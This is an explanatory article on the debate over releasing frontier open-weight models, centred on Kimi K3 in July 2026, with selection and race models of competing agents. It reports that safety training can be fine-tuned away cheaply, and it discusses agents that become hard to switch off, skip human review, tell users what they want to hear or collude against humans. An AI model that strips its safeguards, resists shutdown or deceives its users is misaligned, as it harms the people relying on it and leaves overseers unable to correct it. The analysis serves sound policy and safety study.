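# Open release of frontier AI models and competition among many autonomous agents

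## Open-weight models, autonomous agents and the dispute over release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, which can monitor their use and withdraw access. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have published weights, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The dispute is over whether developers should publish weights even for frontier models, the most capable available at a given date. It dates back to 2015 and reached Washington in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American systems.

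Critics of open release worry about misuse and about many competing AI systems that act on their own and that no one can recall. Supporters expect many widely held systems to check one another, and think openness strengthens defence as well as attack. Both positions depend on technical facts about what a person has after downloading a model.

### What a download contains

A language model is a program that does arithmetic with a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds text to the program and repeatedly adjusts the weights until it predicts well what comes next. Most of the value of the training is in the finished weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

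Publishing a model's weights does not make it open source in the programmer's sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Someone with the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines without the developer seeing any prompts. A hospital might want this to keep patient records private, and a fraudster might want it to avoid detection. The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce a usage policy, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer of an open-weight model can't apply these measures to copies that other people run privately.

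The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing. Companies do this to fit a model to their products, but it can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse to help with harmful tasks. Removing that training takes slightly more work than avoiding safety filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and which a private user can simply leave off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, but the operator of a closed model can block that route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may also use an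 open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A developer also cannot recall an open model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released later that year, which had over three million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, could delete the model's page, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

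These facts do not show how much harm a release does. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow. A weak model may add almost none, even if its safeguards are easy to remove.

### From model to agent

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so a programmer makes it into an agent by running it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may issue, such as opening a web page or running code. The model writes a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes another command. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or somebody stops it.

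An agent's loop can be a short program, so most of the skill has to come from the model, and developers now train for it. In *Kimi-K3* (2026), a Hugging Face page advertising the coming release, Moonshot promised tool calling, browsing and multi-step planning. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim that K3 can sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight".

K3 is free to download, but running it takes computing power, known as inference compute. The weights must be held in the fast memory of specialised chips while the model runs. Nvidia's H100, a common choice, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so twenty would just about hold K3's files. The model also needs working memory, and Spheron, a company that rents out such chips, gives 32 as the documented minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to Northflank, another hosting firm. One installation can serve many agents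 at once, though each uses some of the chips' memory and processing time.

People without a computing cluster can pay to use someone else's. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens in a working day, much of it repeated text, and writes one million. At those rates, one agent would cost $75 a day and ten thousand would cost $750,000. Discounts for repeated text would lower that, but anyone running many agents would still have to keep paying for the chips. Smaller models need far less computing power. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others.

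### The first round, 2015 to 2017

OpenAI was founded on the case for spreading AI widely. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. He wanted a structure under which the technology "belongs to the world". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message.

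OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents. Its founding announcement said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) no longer includes the word "safely".

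The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether releasing AI openly would empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a biography of Musk in which the founders reach this view over dinner. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta repeated the argument in an August 2026 essay.

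Scott Alexander, a blogger, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because the question assumed that somebody could control a superhuman AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral is faster, so he wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. If Dr. Good then publishes his work, he loses that advantage, and "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace of development.

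Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can correct it along the way, because the main question is then who owns it. He argued that the plan fails if powerful AI resists correction or if there is a "hard takeoff", a leap from feeble to superhuman AI in something like a month. He also thought monopoly was the smaller danger, partly because governments tend to break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. In 2015 nobody could check either condition. Since then, rival developers have mostly stayed within months of one another, which looks more like his slow case, although later stages could go differently.

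Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly shared the worry. In an early email that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came nearer, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that people who worked on AI safety were divided.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2016, working paper; Bostrom 2017, *Global Policy*) was, to his knowledge, the first academic treatment of the question. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and ideas. He reasoned that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose that a method of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test once the AI itself works. A developer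 with a year's lead can wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose that lead by waiting. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them goes ahead without the controls. Competition also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or weaker.

A footnote in Bostrom's working paper contains a simple model of why secrecy favours large teams. Building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* that pools its ideas, the probability of finding each one is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *r* = 0.01, a team of ten working for one year is about 9.6 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher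 when one idea is missing, and about 875 times as likely when three are missing. Openness gives everyone the earlier ideas, so small groups can compete again. Open weights go further than the openness Bostrom had in mind, since recipients also get a trained model that few could pay to train themselves.

He saw real gains, since a small group would find it harder to monopolise the benefits of AI, and outsiders might notice dangers that insiders persuade themselves to ignore. Developers would also have less reason to rush if they expected a share of the benefits whoever won. But he also expected a more multipolar world, in which many AI systems or their owners hold comparable power, and this troubled him for several reasons.

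Bostrom raised a concern about the offence–defence balance, meaning how much a given resource or capability helps attackers compared with defenders. If a future weapon is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to defend against, each additional independent actor raises the chance that someone uses it. He also raised an economic concern. Owners of digital workers would keep copying them until one more cost as much, in hardware and electricity, as it earned. This would create selection pressure, the tendency of some kinds of agent to spread because they are copied, funded or used more than others. Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that the programs that won under this pressure would also be the ones with good lives or moral worth.

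He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check on humanity's behalf. AIs that run on the same open code may have the same flaws, and they might form coalitions against human interests. Economists would call such coalitions collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that more openness seemed good in the near term, but that losing the chance to slow down mattered most for long-run risk. He noted that a developer could start open and close later, but that openness it can reverse is not a credible promise to share. OpenAI more or less took that course, and it did not publish the weights of any new large language model between 2019 and 2025.

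### Open models arrive

Open-weight language models spread widely from 2023, the year in which Meta began its Llama series. These are some of the main releases since, with the size of the largest version:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 70 billion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 405 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion |
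| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | 400 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about 120 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion |

Llama 4 disappointed, R1 matched a leading closed model of the time, and Chinese companies took the lead in open models. The capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's abilities, had fallen below a year by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

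In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed.

### July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported benchmark results in which K3 beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in some applications. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that people had had access to the model for only hours and that early scores might overstate its abilities. For eleven days, K3 was in effect a closed model. Customers could buy access but could not inspect or change the model,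 and Moonshot could still have cancelled the release.

Meanwhile, officials in the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models, according to an Axios report of 20 July summarised by PPC Land, a trade publication. One proposal was to put Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that restrictions would harm innovation had blocked every attempt so far, but some of them had since left.

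The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and dozens of others signed at the start. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Shepard (2026) observes that it mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

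The signatories make mostly economic arguments. They argue that open weights let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, create competition at every level down to chips and cloud services, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful uses of it. They ask the government for wider access to computing power and for shared datasets and testing tools, and they ask it not to impose "premature restrictions" on open models.

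Supporters of open release concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Open models, in their view, let many teams look for faults and develop safeguards.

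Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement the company published on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and he accepted their targeted remedies for distillation.

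Amodei rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' wording is softer than his paraphrase. They wrote that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability. They did not compare the gain to defenders with the gain to attackers, which is the central point of the disagreement. The balance may differ between fields. Even in software, where a fix can go out within days, defenders face a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it.

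Amodei bases his proposals on two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He wrote that open weights are irrelevant to this threat because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore wants to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, combat smuggling, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more from the chips they have.

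The lesser fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open models could be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop the people he fears, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

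Moonshot published K3's weights the same day, along with a technical report. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that it also released some of its training software. Under the licence, a business that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million in a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. It is doubtful how far such terms bind anyone. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, although Meta's licence forbade it.

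### Neither a ban nor an absence of limits

Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category, and the signatories accept testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Neither document fits the division in much of that month's commentary, between people who wanted to ban open models and people who wanted no limits on them. Commercial interest does not distinguish the two sides either, because everyone involved has some. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that companies such as Replit, which builds on other people's models, want cheaper ones, and that a ban would have shielded Anthropic from competition.

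Amodei and the signatories differ mostly on timing. Amodei wants evidence of safety before a capable model is released, while the signatories would wait for evidence of harm before restricting one. The difference is modest for a closed model, since the operator can withdraw it when harm appears. If harm comes to light after an open-weight release, new rules can cover the next model but have no effect on existing copies of this one. That favours testing first, though caution has drawbacks too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models could enable acute misuse if released openly, and that others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. Özcan and colleagues would let openness depend on the assessed risk of each model.

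Amodei does not specify what happens to a model that fails his proposed tests. If it cannot be released, testing amounts to a ban on that model, and the dispute shifts to who sets the threshold for passing. The tests would also have to cover versions fine-tuned for harm, since the developer's safeguards may not last long after release. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons because they threaten China too.

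A day later he was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were worried about competitive pressure at a time when AI was speeding up AI research. Bostrom had feared that no developer could risk pausing in a situation much like this one.

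## The argument that open release creates a crowd of competing agents

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for slowing automated AI development on purpose. A slowdown is easier to arrange among a handful of companies than among thousands of people who each hold a copy of the model. Critics of open release expect the thousands, and they expect competition among them to spread agents that hardly anyone would have chosen. Their argument has five steps:

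1. Publishing a model's weights multiplies its independent owners, who can run it without asking the developer or one another.
2. Owners produce variants. They fine-tune the weights, write their own instructions, attach different tools and grant different permissions.
3. Variants that gain money, users or computing power spread, because people copy what works and pay to run more of it.
4. Restraint and human review cost speed. An agent that asks permission or turns down some jobs finishes less work than one that doesn't.
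5. Less restrained agents therefore gain ground, and no owner, company or government can stop the process alone.

An open release almost automatically creates many owners and many variants, because each download contains a copy of the model that its owner can change. Restraint also slows an agent down. If an agent takes one action a minute and must wait twenty minutes for a person to approve one action in every sixty, it needs eighty minutes for an hour's work. An agent without review gets a third more done in the same time. It is less obvious that the faster agent also spreads faster. That happens only if customers want the extra work more than they mind the extra mistakes, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

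### Natural selection among programs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, gave the argument its best-known evolutionary form. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the point that natural selection does not depend on biology. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
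- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents can differ in their goals and abilities. Retention does not require exact copying, because a developer who customises last year's agent keeps most of it, and even one who trains a new model from scratch reuses data, designs and training environments that worked before. Fitness here means only how widely an agent spreads. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft later built a new browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

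Selection of this kind is not necessarily harmful, so Hendrycks's argument also depends on the claim that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI that puts many people out of work as selfish even if it does not know what a human is.

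In his most persuasive example, which also involves no intention, one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so built into a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. When budgets tighten or doubts arise, managers will switch off the first and keep the second. After many such decisions, most of the systems still running will be hard to switch off, although nobody set out to build them that way.

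Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would make AIs kind to humans. Animals help others that can return the favour, but humans may have little to offer an AI that outperforms them at everything. Animals also help relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to themselves. Humans and AIs are not related in this way, so this mechanism would make AIs favour one another. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within a group, but a group of only AIs might beat one that includes humans. Hendrycks also declines to rely on moral insight, since an AI could discover moral truths that are bad for humans, or know what is right and not do it.

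These points are stronger for a distant future than for the present. Today's agents depend on people for electricity, chips and customers, so people still have much to offer them. Hendrycks's historical evidence is also mixed. He argues that competition has already eroded safety, citing the shift from programs like the chess player Deep Blue, which followed rules its makers could inspect, to opaque neural networks. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but in the same period they also learned to train models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, partly because customers wanted it.

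### Breeders and wild populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and change by small, undirected steps. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from their competitors, redesign whole systems at once and have some understanding of what each change will do. The more foresight goes into the changes, the less one can infer about AI from animals shaped by blind selection, such as lions and parasites.

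Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare competition among AI products to domestication. When a farmer breeds only from the calmest cattle, competition is harsh because few animals reproduce, and the result is calmer cattle. Fierce competition among AI products could likewise produce obedience, if buyers want it. Boudry and Friederich nevertheless agree with Hendrycks that if highly capable AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, they would be a grave danger.

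Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. Biology offers plenty of support for this view, since viruses and resistant bacteria cause great harm without any intelligence.

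Boudry replied, most fully in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the danger was real but further off than they suggested. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. The two sides agree about what would be dangerous but not about how close it is. In another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

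Open-weight models do not fit neatly on either side. A person has to download the weights, decide what to change and pay for the chips, so every owner is a breeder. Publishing the weights replaces one breeder with thousands, who have different aims and no common rules. The population goes wild only if agents begin to obtain computing power and make copies without an owner's decision. The section on tests of open models covers how close they are to doing so. Still, open weights are hard to reconcile with the remedy that Müller and his colleagues recommend. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that announced the paper.

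### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had made a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that any such model should include two things. The first is that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can give AIs incentives through contracts, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all day.

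A very small model is enough to test the first of these points. Suppose that 10% of agents are unrestrained, meaning that they skip human review or break rules when it pays, and the other 90% are restrained. Each month the number of unrestrained agents grows by a factor 1 + *g* relative to the others. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 1 + *g* every month. The two groups are equal when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 9, so

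*t* = ln 9 / ln(1 + *g*).

Unrestrained agents make up half the population after about 45 months with a 5% monthly advantage, or about 12 months with a 20% advantage. Even if only 1% of agents are unrestrained at first, a 5% advantage takes them to half in under eight years.

If a penalty removes a fraction *L* of unrestrained agents each month, because customers drop them, hosting companies ban them or courts shut down their owners, the ratio is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *L*) each month. The ratio falls whenever *L* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). That threshold is about 4.8% a month for a 5% advantage and 16.7% for a 20% advantage.

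| Monthly advantage | Monthly penalty | Unrestrained share after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 26% | 67% |
| 5% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | none | 90% | over 99% |
| 20% | 8% | 54% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 1% |

So Cowen was right to want a model. The same process leads to almost complete takeover or near extinction, depending on whether the penalty is larger than the advantage, and a verbal argument cannot say which it is. Hendrycks does cite some mathematics, the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

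Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait (1 for an unrestrained agent, 0 for a restrained one), *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more successors. The second covers changes between an agent and its successors, for instance when an owner retrains it. In the example without a penalty, the first term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.005, so the unrestrained share rises from 10% to about 10.45% in the first month. The equation holds whatever the numbers are. If customers punish unrestrained agents enough, the first term is negative and the equation describes the spread of restraint.

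Cowen's expectation that people will choose pleasing agents is a reasonable argument for a large penalty where bad behaviour harms the agent's owner. A company whose agent deletes its customer records will replace the agent. It has less reason to do so if the agent lies to a competitor, floods a public forum with advertisements or quietly breaks a rule and makes money by it. An agent can obey its owner and still harm other people. Hendrycks adds that buyers select for what looks useful. An agent that knows more than its user may please him more by telling him what he expects to hear than by telling him the truth.

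Contracts have the same limitation. In economics, principal-agent theory studies how an employer (the principal) can get a worker (the agent) to serve it when it sees only the results. Cowen notes that if the worker does not mind risk, a contract can in principle achieve the best possible result. Roughly, the worker pays the employer a fixed sum and keeps all the gains and losses from the work, so it has every reason to work well. For this to work with an AI, the AI would have to care about its pay, and the losses would have to include those that fall on outsiders. A court or regulator can charge for outsiders' losses only if it can find the owner.

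Open weights matter to this model because they affect who can impose the penalty. Suppose unrestrained agents have a 5% advantage and face an 8% penalty, but half of them run on private machines that the penalty never reaches. The hosted half dwindles, but the private half keeps its full advantage, and unrestrained agents still reach half the population after about 59 months, compared with 45 without any penalty. So even a penalty larger than the advantage delays them by only about 14 months. This assumes that private agents grow as fast as hosted ones, which may overstate their growth, since their owners have to buy or rent chips and lack the hosts' economies of scale.

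All of these rates are invented, and the growth advantage of real unrestrained agents may not be constant or even positive. The section on experiments with competing agents covers attempts to measure it.

### Ten holders or a thousand

The argument has another strand that needs no selection at all. If many people hold a dangerous tool, one of them may misuse it or lose control of it, even if nearly all are careful. Suppose each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does is

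1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* = 0.001, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. Bostrom's worry about cheap and ruinous weapons, described in the previous section, rests on the same reasoning.

Failures may not be independent. Holders of an open model run copies or near-copies of the same weights, so a shared flaw of the kind Bostrom feared could make their systems fail together. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, the probability of a disaster is 0.1% a year however many holders there are. With a thousand holders, the expected number of failures is one a year whether failures are independent or shared, but shared failures happen all at once. Independent failures are worse if a single one is catastrophic, as with a pandemic, while shared failures are worse if society can absorb failures one at a time but not all together.

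The formula also uses the same *p* for every holder, but real holders differ. Suppose that 990 holders each have a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, and ten reckless ones each have a risk of one in twenty. The total yearly risk is about 46%, and the risk from the ten alone is 40%. If those ten could have obtained a closed model anyway, releasing it openly adds little risk. If its operator would have turned them away, they account for most of the added risk. The marginal risk of open release therefore depends more on who downloads the model than on how many people do.

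*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, focused on a few laboratories and governments. A 2025 post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" …*, criticised it for leaving out open models and the wider range of people who can use them. The post predicted that some owners would deliberately give up control of their agents or run them without safeguards in financial markets. It also drew attention to the lag between closed and open models. If a closed model frightens its developers one year and an open model matches it the next, people without the developers' precautions will soon be running models with the same abilities.

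Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments that he would worry much more about biological weapons if someone could show him ten groups that wanted to build a "super virus" and lacked only the know-how that a language model could give them. In effect he was asking how many reckless holders there would be. He also thought, without much confidence, that a model a year behind would hardly matter during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI, because an army of far stronger systems would detect and stop whoever misused it. That reply depends on the stronger systems being on the right side and on somebody using them for very extensive surveillance. It also hardly covers a slower period in which open and closed models stay close in capability.

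### Harm without a culprit

In both the selection model and the many-holders formula, some agents are worse than others. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how things could go badly wrong even without a particularly bad agent. He focuses on processes that continue regardless of who performs which step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front may change places with those at the back, and the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

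In his main story, about a "production web", researchers publish an algorithm for planning and language, and rival companies turn it into software that manages firms. Firms that hand over more decisions to the software work faster, so the others follow or fall behind. Eventually the most automated firms, in mining, construction and manufacturing, trade mainly with one another and need almost no one else. They produce plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the firms are not serving them, they depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms keep using up land, water and air until humans can't survive.

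Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. The ending stays the same because competition always rewards whoever produces faster. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, that corrects departures from the path. Regulating or even shutting down one company leaves the pressure in place, and another company takes over its role.

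Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that one learns more from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than from what particular firms may do. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, has a separate category, "diffusion of responsibility", for harm from AI built by many scattered creators, none of whom is uniquely accountable.

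Human review offers less protection in these stories than one might hope. Critch describes a short war between two countries that each use AI to detect an attack and have promised to retaliate with everything they have. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically when a detector malfunctions. In the other, people decide, but they have orders to act on what the detector reports, so they slow the retaliation without correcting the error.

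Critch presents the stories as possibilities and does not assign them probabilities. One reader who admired the post still found its assumption of efficient markets unconvincing. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, customers may refuse automated services, and laws hold back changes that would save money. Another reader thought that the largest dangers come from the aims of particular AI systems and that the post distracted from them. The main story also has a gap, because owners would presumably not want software that faithfully served them to destroy the air they breathe. Critch mentions that the software's real objectives are opaque and come from training for profitable business practice, so some of the trouble seems to come from the agents themselves. Still, pollution and overfishing show that people can jointly produce a result that few of them want, though governments have sometimes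 stopped both.

The slow versions need a published algorithm and competing companies, but not published weights. Open release is central to the fastest version, in which a company releases open-source bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use the software to create organisations that run without staff and make deals on their own. Five of these organisations are running after 30 days, and dozens after 60. The company cannot recall them because anyone can start another.

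### A race between developers

Competition also affects how much care goes into an AI model before anyone can use it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

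A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by taking more risks.

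The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same *s* and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

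*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, everyone knows everyone's, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two sample settings:

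| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

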